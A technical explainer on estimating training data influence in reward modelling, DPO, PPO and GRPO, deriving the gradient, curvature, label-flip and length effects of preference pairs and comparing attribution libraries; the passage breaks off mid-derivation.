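# Estimating the Influence of Training Data in Preference Optimization and Reinforcement Learning

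## What influence estimation measures and what it assumes about training

Influence estimation, also called training data attribution, is the study of how individual training examples affect a machine-learning model's behaviour. Its methods take a trained model and one measurable behaviour, such as the probability of a certain answer, and score each training example by roughly how much its inclusion in the training data raised or lowered that probability. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled examples, choose data for fine-tuning, and trace the sources of unwanted behaviour.

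Nearly all of the theory of influence estimation comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns from a dataset assembled before training starts. Large language models are first trained this way, then trained further on judgements of quality. In preference optimization, each judgement compares two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Influence methods rest on assumptions about training, and several of these no longer hold in the later stages.

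### Leaving one example out

Take a training set of $n$ examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and a model with parameters $\theta$. The loss $\ell(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on example $z$, and training looks for the parameters that make the average loss smallest:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i,\theta).$$

Next comes the attribution target $f(\theta)$, the single number whose change one wants to explain. It could be the loss on some validation data or the log-probability of a particular response. The leave-one-out effect of an example $z$ is the change in the target when training is repeated without it:

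$$f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters that training reaches on the other $n-1$ examples.

An influence score estimates this quantity with the sign reversed, so a positive score means training on the example raised the target. A positive score therefore indicates a harmful example when the target is a validation loss, but an example that made a response more likely when the target is that response's log-probability.

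Measuring the effect directly requires retraining the model once per example, which is infeasible for a large model. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that if a dataset holds several near copies of an example, deleting one of them changes almost nothing, even though the copies together may matter a great deal. In practice, people often want to know the influence of a group of examples. Most methods estimate this by adding up the individual scores, which assumes that the effect of removing a set is close to the sum of its leave-one-out effects. This assumption, which Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) state in *Bergson* for the methods in their software library, fails for sets of near copies.

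### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a technique from robust statistics to this problem. Instead of deleting an example, they change its weight by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ and ask how fast the trained parameters move. The reweighted parameters are

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta).$$

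At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$, where $R$ is the average training loss and $\nabla$ the gradient with respect to the parameters. Differentiating that equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

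Here $H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. An example in the training set already has weight $1/n$, and the chain rule turns a movement of the parameters into a movement of the target. The influence score of $z$ is then

$$I(z)=-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

A small example shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ fitted to ten data points by the squared error $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, so that training returns their mean. Let the mean be 5 and one of the points be 14. The Hessian is 1, the gradient for that point is $5-14=-9$, and with $\theta$ itself as the target, the formula gives a score of $0.9$. The mean of the other nine points is 4, so including the point actually raised the target by 1. The formula underestimates the effect because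 it extrapolates from an infinitesimal change in the point's weight to its complete removal. The gap shrinks as the dataset grows.

When the model fits an example badly, the example's gradient is large, so outliers get large scores. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. An example has a large influence if it moves the parameters in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrain.

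Koh and Liang tested the formula on a logistic regression trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training points with the largest scores for one test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. Logistic regression is a favorable case, though, because with regularization its loss has a single minimum and the optimizer reaches it.

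### Tracing the gradient steps

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, starts from the training run itself and needs no minimum. At step $t$ the optimizer draws a minibatch $B_t$ of $b$ examples and moves the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t),$$

with $\eta_t$ the learning rate. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives the change in the target:

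$$f(\theta_{t+1})-f(\theta_t)\approx\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)=-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t).$$

Each example in the batch gets its own term of the sum. Adding these terms over all the steps that used the example produces its score:

$$I_{\text{TracIn}}(z)=-\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t).$$

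Garima and colleagues measure influence on a loss and count a reduction as positive, so their version has no minus sign. The logic is the same in both versions. If an example's gradient points the same way as the gradient of a test loss, a step that lowers the example's loss also lowers the test loss. On a small MNIST network, the change in test loss that the expansion predicted at a step had a Pearson correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

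Tracking every step of a long training run is impractical, so the usual version sums over a few saved checkpoints, as if training had visited the example once at each. The choice of checkpoints affects the results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an early checkpoint helped find more mislabelled deer and frogs and a later one more mislabelled trucks, presumably because the network learns the classes at different times. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training tracked the full sum better than the last one did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that using only selected checkpoints can reduce accuracy.

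TracIn and the influence function measure different things. TracIn divides the change in the target over one training run among the examples. It credits each example for the steps that used it, but does not count how those steps changed every later gradient. The influence function compares two completed training runs, one with the example and one without. Near copies of an example each receive credit under TracIn, but can all have near-zero influence under this leave-one-out comparison.

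### The inverse Hessian in a large model

For a model with $p$ parameters, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations. With billions of parameters, the matrix is too large to store. The Hessian of a deep network also may not be invertible, so implementations commonly add a small constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal (damping). Most work keeps the formula and approximates the inverse, but *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the inversion with statistics gathered by sampling parameters around the trained model.

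The approximation that needs the least compute replaces $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix. The score becomes an inner product of two gradients, which is what TracIn computes at a single checkpoint, up to a constant. This ignores how much a change in the parameters would raise the loss on the other training data. When Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian for a classifier that separates the digits 1 and 7, every training image of a 7 counted as helpful for a test image of a 7, whereas the full formula marked many of them as harmful.

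The conjugate gradient method solves for the vector $s=H^{-1}\nabla f$ without forming the matrix $H$. It minimizes $\tfrac12 s^\top Hs-\nabla f^\top s$, and each iteration needs only the product $Hs$, which automatic differentiation computes in about the time a gradient takes. Once $s$ is known, scoring each training example takes one inner product. Each iteration still requires a full pass over the data, which is slow, so Koh and Liang also tried a stochastic recursion (known as LiSSA) that samples one example at a time. On MNIST it was accurate with ten repeats of 5,000 iterations, which is fewer draws in total than there were training images.

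K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC treat each layer of a neural network separately. They approximate the layer's part of the Hessian by the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so both methods only need to invert the small matrices. EK-FAC also corrects the eigenvalues of the approximation.

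*DataInf* (2023) gets a closed form by changing the order of two operations. It approximates the Hessian by an average of outer products $v_iv_i^\top$, where $v_i$ is the gradient of training example $i$, plus damping. Inverting that average is hard. Inverting one term is easy, because a rank-one matrix plus a multiple of the identity has a simple inverse, and DataInf averages the easy inverses instead:

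$$H^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n\left(I-\frac{v_iv_i^\top}{\lambda+v_i^\top v_i}\right).$$

Multiplying this by two gradients leaves only inner products between gradient vectors. The method averages inverses instead of inverting the average, so the result has an error that more computation will not remove. The method suits LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and freezes the rest of the model.

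Random projection shrinks the gradients themselves by multiplying each one by the same random matrix. The resulting vectors are much shorter but have roughly the same inner products, and any curvature matrix built from them is small enough to invert. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee et al., 2025) combines DataInf with this type of compression. It reduces each of the reward model's gradients, which have 42 million entries, from about 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

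These shortcuts reduce accuracy, as shown by the leaderboard in the October 2026 release of EleutherAI's *Bergson*, which tests methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. Its main measure is the linear datamodeling score. The score is computed by retraining the model on many subsets of the data, predicting each outcome by adding up influence scores, and taking the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, scores 0.931. EK-FAC scores 0.685 when refined with conjugate gradients and 0.454 alone. Gradient cosine similarity, the identity approximation with gradient lengths normalized, scores 0.156, which is lower than the 0.220 of BM25, an ordinary keyword search that does not use the model.

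The keyword search does even better on a second measure. Retraining without the 1% of examples it ranked highest raised the loss on a held-out query by 0.062 more than random removal did, compared with 0.070 for EK-FAC, and the confidence intervals overlap. So the inverse Hessian is worth computing mainly when the whole ranking matters. These figures are all for next-token prediction on a fixed dataset.

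### The losses of the training stages

Either formula requires the loss of the training stage being studied. Below, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, assigns to $y$ given $x$.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. The loss is the negative log-probability of each token $y_t$ given everything before it:

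$$\ell_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

A reward model learns to score responses from preference pairs, each made of a prompt, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The model outputs a number $r_\theta(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry loss, which Min and colleagues use, turns the difference of two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first response:

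$$\ell_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same pairs and skips the separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry form but replaces the score with an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the policy to it:

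$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that works in rounds. In each round the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generates rollouts (responses or, in a game, sequences of moves), and the optimizer then updates the policy on them for a number of steps. Every action $a$ in a state $s$ gets an advantage $\hat A$, an estimate of how much better it did than the policy's average. For a language model the action is the next token and the state is the text so far. With the ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$, PPO maximizes the average of

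$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-c,1+c)\,\hat A\big),$$

and the loss is the negative of this, usually with extra terms for a value model and for randomness. The clipping removes the incentive to move far in one round: when an action with a positive advantage has become more than $1+c$ times as likely as it was, its gradient drops to zero.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from the DeepSeekMath paper, as the comments in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* note. It keeps the clipped ratio and does without a value model. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and each response is compared with its siblings:

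$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$. An example configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* samples 16 responses per prompt.

### Four assumptions, and where they fail

The supervised formulas rest on four assumptions about training:

- The dataset is fixed before training starts.
- The loss is a sum over separate examples.
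- The final parameters sit near a minimum of that loss.
- The optimizer is plain gradient descent.

The influence function relies on the first three assumptions. TracIn in its standard form does not require the parameters to be at a minimum, but it does rely on the fourth assumption because it takes the parameter change directly from the gradient.

Assuming a fixed dataset is reasonable for supervised fine-tuning, and for reward modelling and DPO if the pairs were collected beforehand. The assumption fails for PPO and GRPO because removing a rollout changes the policy, which then generates different rollouts in every later round. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Snapshot of Influence* that scores which ignore these later changes can be far from the true effect, with errors that may grow exponentially over the rounds.

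Supervised fine-tuning again satisfies the assumption that each example has its own term in the loss. Reward modelling and DPO satisfy it only if the example is the whole pair, since neither response has a loss of its own. GRPO violates it. If four responses to a prompt earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are about 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. Without the successful response, the remaining three have identical rewards, so their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The formula for removing one example holds the other terms of the loss constant, but removing this response changes the terms for the other three. PPO has a milder version of this problem because its advantages depend on a value model trained on other rollouts.

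The third assumption is weak at every stage. Garima and colleagues note that people rarely train deep models to even moderate convergence. Stopping early can leave a Hessian with negative eigenvalues, in which case $H^{-1}$ no longer describes how a minimum shifts under a small perturbation. With preference losses, if the model can rank every training pair correctly, the loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so there is no finite minimum to be near. In PPO and GRPO, the objective changes from round to round, so the final parameters do not minimize any single function of the training data.

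Hardly anyone trains a language model with plain gradient descent at any stage. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls TracIn's idealized setting, one example per step and no momentum, unrealistic. Developers usually use Adam or its variant AdamW, which keeps a running average of past gradients and divides each coordinate of the step by a running estimate of the gradient's size in that coordinate. An example's gradient therefore keeps moving the parameters for many steps after its own batch, and the direction of its effect depends on earlier gradients. Garima and colleagues accept that the derivation has to change for such optimizers, but they expect the checkpoint formula to remain useful as it is.

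Some evidence suggests that influence estimates improve when they account for the optimizer more accurately. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, removed single training sequences from a GPT-2 run with AdamW, replayed the training, and compared the results with several influence scores. A method that follows AdamW's updates through the rest of the run reached a rank correlation of 0.845, compared with 0.664 for EK-FAC, which uses only the final model. The first method also tracks how early steps affect later ones, so we cannot attribute the whole gain to its treatment of AdamW.

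### What current software supports

Two recent libraries bring these methods to large language models. dattri-LLM, which appeared in September 2026, attaches hooks to a model's layers and records a gradient for each example whenever a training loop runs its backward pass. The loop needs no changes, so in principle the library works with any loss the loop computes. Liu and colleagues give a code example with the GRPO trainer from TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training. The *TRL documentation* also lists a DPO trainer, which the hooks should handle in the same way. However, all of Liu and colleagues' comparisons with retraining use next-token loss. They link to a repository but say they will officially release the code only after the paper is accepted.

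Bergson, a library from the research group EleutherAI, computes the loss itself. Its documentation lists two loss functions, cross-entropy and a KL divergence between output distributions. If the dataset has a column of rewards, the library switches to the policy gradient of Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO includes that division. For a model trained with it, Bergson's gradients would therefore differ from those used in training by a factor that varies from prompt to prompt, which can reorder a ranking across prompts.

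| Stage | dattri-LLM | Bergson |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Supported; next-token loss checked against retraining | Supported; checked against retraining |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | Hooks should capture it; no reported run | No built-in loss |
| DPO | Hooks should capture it; no reported run | No built-in loss |
| PPO | Hooks should capture it; no reported run | No clipped loss |
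| GRPO | Code example with TRL; no retraining check | Dr. GRPO gradient from a reward column |

Quirke and colleagues describe only one application of Bergson's GRPO option, which uses it to define the attribution target. A language model graded a set of responses for misaligned behaviour. Because that behaviour has no differentiable loss of its own, the researchers used the gradient of the GRPO loss on the graded responses as the target. They then scored the training data against it and removed the highest-scoring data. This reduced misaligned behaviour about as much as filtering with WildGuard, a purpose-built classifier of harmful text, and in some cases more. The result is decent evidence that a policy-gradient loss can serve as a target, but it does not show whether the scores can be trusted when the training data are themselves rollouts.

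## How a preference pair enters the influence formula

The influence formula uses the gradient of a training stage's loss on one example and the Hessian of the stage's average loss. For a preference pair, both come from the reward margin, which is the difference between the two responses' scores, because the loss depends on the responses only through this difference.

### The gradient of a pair

Write $D=r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)$ for the reward margin, so that the Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(D)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $D$ is $-(1-\sigma(D))$, and the chain rule gives

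$$\nabla\ell_{\text{BT}}=-(1-\sigma(D))\,d,\qquad d=\nabla r_\theta(x,y^+)-\nabla r_\theta(x,y^-).$$

The vector $d$ is the direction in parameter space that widens the margin fastest. The model gives the recorded label probability $\sigma(D)$, so the weight $1-\sigma(D)$ is the probability it gives to the opposite label. The weight is close to zero for a pair the model confidently ranks in the right order, and close to one for a pair it confidently ranks in the wrong order. The weight never exceeds one, whereas the gradient of a squared error grows without limit as the error grows. A pair can therefore have a very large gradient only if $d$ is long.

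In the influence formula the two minus signs cancel:

$$I(z)=\frac{1-\sigma(D)}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}d.$$

Anything the two responses have in common drops out of $d$. If a feature of the reward model depends only on the prompt, such as whether the question is about medicine, it adds the same amount to both scores, so the pair gives no gradient to that feature's weight. Similarly, a pair of equally polite answers has almost no effect on how the model scores politeness, however polite they are. To find the pairs that made a model polite, one has to look for pairs whose responses differ in politeness. A text search for polite answers would return many pairs that had no such effect.

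### Curvature, and why the losses are not convex in the parameters

Differentiating the pair's loss a second time gives

$$\nabla^2\ell_{\text{BT}}=\sigma(D)(1-\sigma(D))\,dd^\top-(1-\sigma(D))\,\nabla^2D.$$

The first term comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the margin and is never negative. The second comes from the curvature of the margin as a function of the parameters, and it can have either sign.

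Some papers leave out the second term. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) write that the losses for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and DPO "are all convex" and that applying DataInf to them is therefore theoretically sound. The preference losses are convex in the margin, but they need not be convex in the network's parameters. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) correctly state that their general preference loss is convex in the difference between two log-probabilities. To see how convexity in the parameters can fail, let the margin be a product of two parameters, $D=ab$, as in a two-layer network with one unit per layer. At $a=b=1$ and at $a=b=-1$, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313. Halfway between these points, at $a=b=0$, the loss is 0.693, which is impossible for a convex function because its value at a midpoint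 cannot exceed its values at both ends.

The claim does hold when the margin is linear in the parameters, because then $\nabla^2D=0$. A Bradley–Terry reward model meets this condition if training updates only its output layer. So does the log-linear policy in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), which multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(v^\top\phi(x,y))$ and divides by a normalizer $Z_v(x)$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so their normalizers cancel and the DPO margin is $\beta v^\top\delta$, with $\delta=\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)$. An ordinary language model's margin is not linear, even if training updates only the last layer, because the model normalizes at every token. Once the two responses diverge, their normalizers depend on different prefixes and no longer cancel.

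DataInf and EK-FAC avoid negative curvature by building their matrices from first derivatives, which leaves out the second term. The result is an average of matrices of the form $\sigma(D)(1-\sigma(D))\,dd^\top$, which is usually singular. Each pair adds curvature only along its own direction $d$. If moving the parameters in some direction changes the two scores within each pair by the same amount, no margin changes and the curvature in that direction is zero. The simplest example is adding a constant to every reward. Min and colleagues state the influence function under the standard assumption of strong convexity, which rules out such directions. In their computation, DataInf's damping constant $\lambda$ makes the inverse exist.

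The size of the damping term $\lambda$ affects the score along directions in which the two responses differ only slightly. If the curvature along such a direction is 0.001, the inverse multiplies that component by 500 when $\lambda$ is 0.001, but by only about 10 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. $\lambda$ therefore affects how much a score depends on features that the preference data rarely contrast. It has no effect along a direction of exactly zero curvature, because no training pair has a component there.

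DataInf also misestimates the size of each pair's curvature. Its outer product for a pair is $(1-\sigma(D))^2dd^\top$, and the curvature term above is $\sigma(D)/(1-\sigma(D))=e^D$ times as large. DataInf understates the curvature of a pair with $D=2$ by a factor of 7.4 and overstates that of a pair with $D=-2$ by the same factor. These errors average out if the model's preference probabilities match how often the labels go each way. They probably do not after several passes over the same pairs, when the model is overconfident about the labels it has seen.

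### The DPO formula

The gradient of DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, because the frozen reference model contributes nothing. With $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, the direction becomes $d=\beta(g^+-g^-)$ and the pair's gradient is

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta(1-\sigma(D))(g^+-g^-).$$

For given policy parameters, the reference model affects this gradient only through $D$, which appears only in the weight. At the start of training, the policy matches the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* notes.

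Later in training, a pair's weight can fall even though the policy is still more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) stresses that the DPO margin compares ratios of policy to reference probability, not the policy's raw probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −30, and after some training the policy gives them −45 and −35. The log-ratios are now 5 and −5, a gap of 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm). With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 1, and the weight on the pair's gradient has fallen by almost half, from 0.5 to 0.269. The policy still rates the rejected response about 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one.

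Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, put the DPO gradient into the influence formula. Their attribution target is the average DPO loss on $m$ validation pairs, and they replace the inverse Hessian with the identity. They count a reduction in loss as positive. With the sign converted, so that a positive score means that the pair raised the validation loss, and a constant factor of $1/n$ left out, their formula is

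$$I(z)\propto-\beta^2\,w\,\Big\langle\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m w_j\,(g_j^+-g_j^-),\;g^+-g^-\Big\rangle,$$

where $w=1-\sigma(D)$ is the weight of the training pair and $w_j$ the weight of validation pair $j$. For one validation pair, the inner product expands into four comparisons between responses:

$$\langle g_j^+,g^+\rangle-\langle g_j^+,g^-\rangle-\langle g_j^-,g^+\rangle+\langle g_j^-,g^-\rangle.$$

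A training pair lowers the validation loss when its chosen response has a gradient similar to that of the validation pair's chosen response, and its rejected response has a gradient similar to that of the validation pair's rejected response. Similarity between one pair's chosen response and the other's rejected response has the opposite effect, so the formula subtracts it. If all four responses discuss the same subject, the four similarities may be large and nearly equal. For example, if the two matching comparisons give 100 and 99 and the two crossed ones give 97 and 98, the total is only 4. Comparing only the chosen responses, as one might after supervised fine-tuning, would give 100, most of which comes from the shared subject and is unrelated to the preference.

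Zhang and colleagues also derive the formula for SLiC, a preference method with a hinge loss that is zero once the margin passes 1. The weights are then either one or zero, so a pair that the model has already separated by more than 1 gets a score of exactly zero. In DPO, the score only approaches zero as the margin grows. These well-separated pairs fall in the middle of the ranking, between pairs that lower the validation loss and pairs that raise it, which is where Zhang and colleagues found the most useful training data.

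The near-zero scores come partly from approximating the Hessian by the identity. At $D=5$ the gradient weight is 0.0067, but the factor $\sigma(D)(1-\sigma(D))$ in the curvature is almost the same. If most pairs have large margins, the inverse Hessian grows by about as much as the gradients shrink, and well-learned pairs can keep a sizeable score. Damping limits this growth once the curvature falls below $\lambda$.

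Computing even the simplified formula is slow. It took Zhang and colleagues about 10 hours on an H100, a high-end data-centre GPU, for 5,000 training pairs and a Llama model with one billion parameters. Their faster substitute uses TracIn's first-order expansion with the roles of training and validation data reversed. After one small gradient step on the validation loss, the loss on a training pair falls by roughly the required inner product times the learning rate. Measuring that fall requires only the pair's losses under the current model and an auxiliary model that has taken the step, with no gradient for each pair. On a small Qwen model, the substitute had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the full score. The auxiliary model in these experiments is trained on the validation pairs for much longer than one step, so the expansion motivates the method but does not guarantee its accuracy.

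The training pair's own margin also correlated with its influence score, at 0.67 on the Llama model, even though large margins shrink the score. A likely reason is that pairs with negative margins have large weights and often oppose the validation pairs, so their scores are strongly harmful, while pairs with large margins have scores near zero.

### Removing a pair and flipping its label

Someone who suspects that a label is wrong can delete the pair or reverse it, and the two changes have different effects. Deleting the pair takes away its gradient, $-(1-\sigma(D))\,d$. Reversing the label replaces the loss with $-\log\sigma(-D)$, whose gradient is $\sigma(D)\,d$. The change in gradient is

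$$\sigma(D)\,d-\big(-(1-\sigma(D))\,d\big)=d,$$

whatever the margin. To first order, a flip therefore changes the target by $-\frac1n\nabla f^\top H^{-1}d$, and removal changes it by $1-\sigma(D)$ times as much in the same direction.

| Margin $D$ | Weight taken away by removal | Weight of the change from a flip | Flip effect relative to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 1 | 1.1 times |
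| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 times |
| 1 (DPO, $\beta=0.1$, log-ratio gap of 10 nats) | 0.269 | 1 | 3.7 times |
| 2 | 0.119 | 1 | 8.4 times |

For a pair that the model currently gets wrong, removing the pair and flipping its label have nearly the same effect, because the reversed pair would already be well fitted and would add little. The effects differ more for pairs the model has learned. Suppose a mislabelled pair has been in the data for several epochs and its margin has reached 2. Its removal score is small, and may rank below those of correctly labelled pairs that the model finds hard. Its flip score is more than eight times as large. Ranking by flip score is therefore better for choosing which labels to send back to an annotator, while ranking by removal score is better for choosing which pairs to delete.

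Flipping a pair does not change the factor $\sigma(D)(1-\sigma(D))$, which is the same for $D$ and $-D$, so the approximate Hessian built from these factors does not change either. Removing a pair also takes its curvature out of the average, which the standard influence function ignores. Still, a flip is the larger change whenever the margin is positive, so a first-order estimate must extrapolate further for a flip.

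### How response length distorts DPO scores

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and so is its gradient:

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The norm of the summed token gradients grows with the square root of the number of tokens if the gradients point in unrelated directions, and in proportion to the number of tokens if they point the same way. A 400-token response would then have a gradient norm two to four times that of a 100-token response from token count alone. In a DPO pair with one long and one short response, the long one can dominate $g^+-g^-$, and the score then mostly reflects that response.

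A reward model usually has no such sum. In the models of Min and colleagues, an added layer computes the reward from the hidden state of the last token. The gradient for that layer's weights is that hidden state, however long the response. Gradients for earlier layers flow back through all the tokens, so length can still matter, but the loss does not add a separate term for each token. A reward model may also learn from its data to prefer long answers, which is a bias in its judgements rather than in the influence scores.

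In supervised fine-tuning, the distortion is often the opposite, because the loss is commonly an average over tokens, and averaging many partly unrelated gradients produces a shorter vector. *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing instruction-tuning data, reports that gradient norms fall as completions get longer. Without normalization, its scores overweighted short examples, and the training data selected with them was markedly worse. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) describes the same bias.

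*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) shows how badly this can mislead. The study scored fine-tuning examples by how much they were predicted to damage a model's safety. Without normalization, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples averaged 12 tokens. But short examples were not especially dangerous. A model trained on examples selected by length instead, averaging 3 tokens, had the lowest attack success rate of the five sets, 1.82%. The remedy was to normalize the gradient separately in each module of the network.

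Long texts can instead receive the highest influence scores. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), searches of pretraining data without normalization often returned long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. DPO should also favor long texts because it sums log-probabilities over tokens. This complicates comparisons across training stages. Li and colleagues average the supervised loss over tokens but use the summed form for DPO, so the same long example may seem to have little influence in the first stage and much more in the second only because the losses are calculated differently.

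The usual correction replaces the inner product with cosine similarity. A preference pair's gradient is $-(1-\sigma(D))\,d$, so dividing it by its length removes the weight $1-\sigma(D)$ as well as the effect of response length on the size of $d$. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin then scores the same as a badly misranked pair whose $d$ has the same direction. In DPO, the reference model affects the training gradient only through that weight, so its effect is removed too. LESS first passes the gradient through Adam's running averages, which makes the cancellation only approximate.

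Another option is to divide each response's gradient by its number of tokens before subtracting. This keeps the margin weight but changes the loss. The result, $g^+/|y^+|-g^-/|y^-|$, is the direction for SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares average log-probabilities per token and has no reference model. It is therefore the correct gradient for a model trained with SimPO, but not for one trained with DPO, which uses a different loss.

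Whether to normalize depends on the purpose of the score. A long pair moves a DPO model's parameters further, so the raw inner product is the better estimate of the leave-one-out effect. Cosine similarity is better at finding pairs whose content is relevant to the target, so it helps with data selection, but a cosine score is not a prediction of how much the target would change.

### Choosing the target

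Three targets are common for preference-trained models, and they can rank the same training pairs differently.

| Target | Gradient of the target | Meaning of a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on validation pairs | average of $-(1-\sigma(D_j))\,d_j$ | The training pair made the validation preferences harder to satisfy |
| Margin of one pair | $d_j$ | The training pair widened the gap between two given responses |
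| Log-probability of one response | $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | The training pair made that response more likely |

A validation loss gives more weight to pairs the model gets wrong. For example, a validation pair with a margin of −2 has 7.4 times the weight of one with a margin of 2. This is useful for finding the causes of errors, but it works poorly for explaining a behaviour the model has fully acquired, because the loss is nearly flat on pairs that express that behaviour. The average margin avoids this problem by giving every pair equal weight.

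Influence scores depend on the pairs in the target. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) adapts LESS to DPO and builds 150 validation pairs, each with a harmful response as the chosen one and a harmless response as the rejected one. Training pairs that lower the loss on this set push the model towards the harmful responses. Li and colleagues instead pair the model's own outputs from before and after the training stage they study, so their target captures the change that training produced, including any changes in style.

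For a reward model, a margin is usually a better target than a single reward, because the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the overall level of the scores. A rise in one reward means little if every other reward rose with it. A language model's probabilities must sum to one, so they cannot all rise together. In DPO, the log-probability of one response is therefore a meaningful target, and the margin is sometimes the wrong one.

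The trouble with the margin is that it can grow while both responses become less likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what one gradient step on a pair does to each of its own responses. With $C=\eta\beta(1-\sigma(D))$, the first-order changes are

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big),$$

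$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\|g^-\|^2\big).$$

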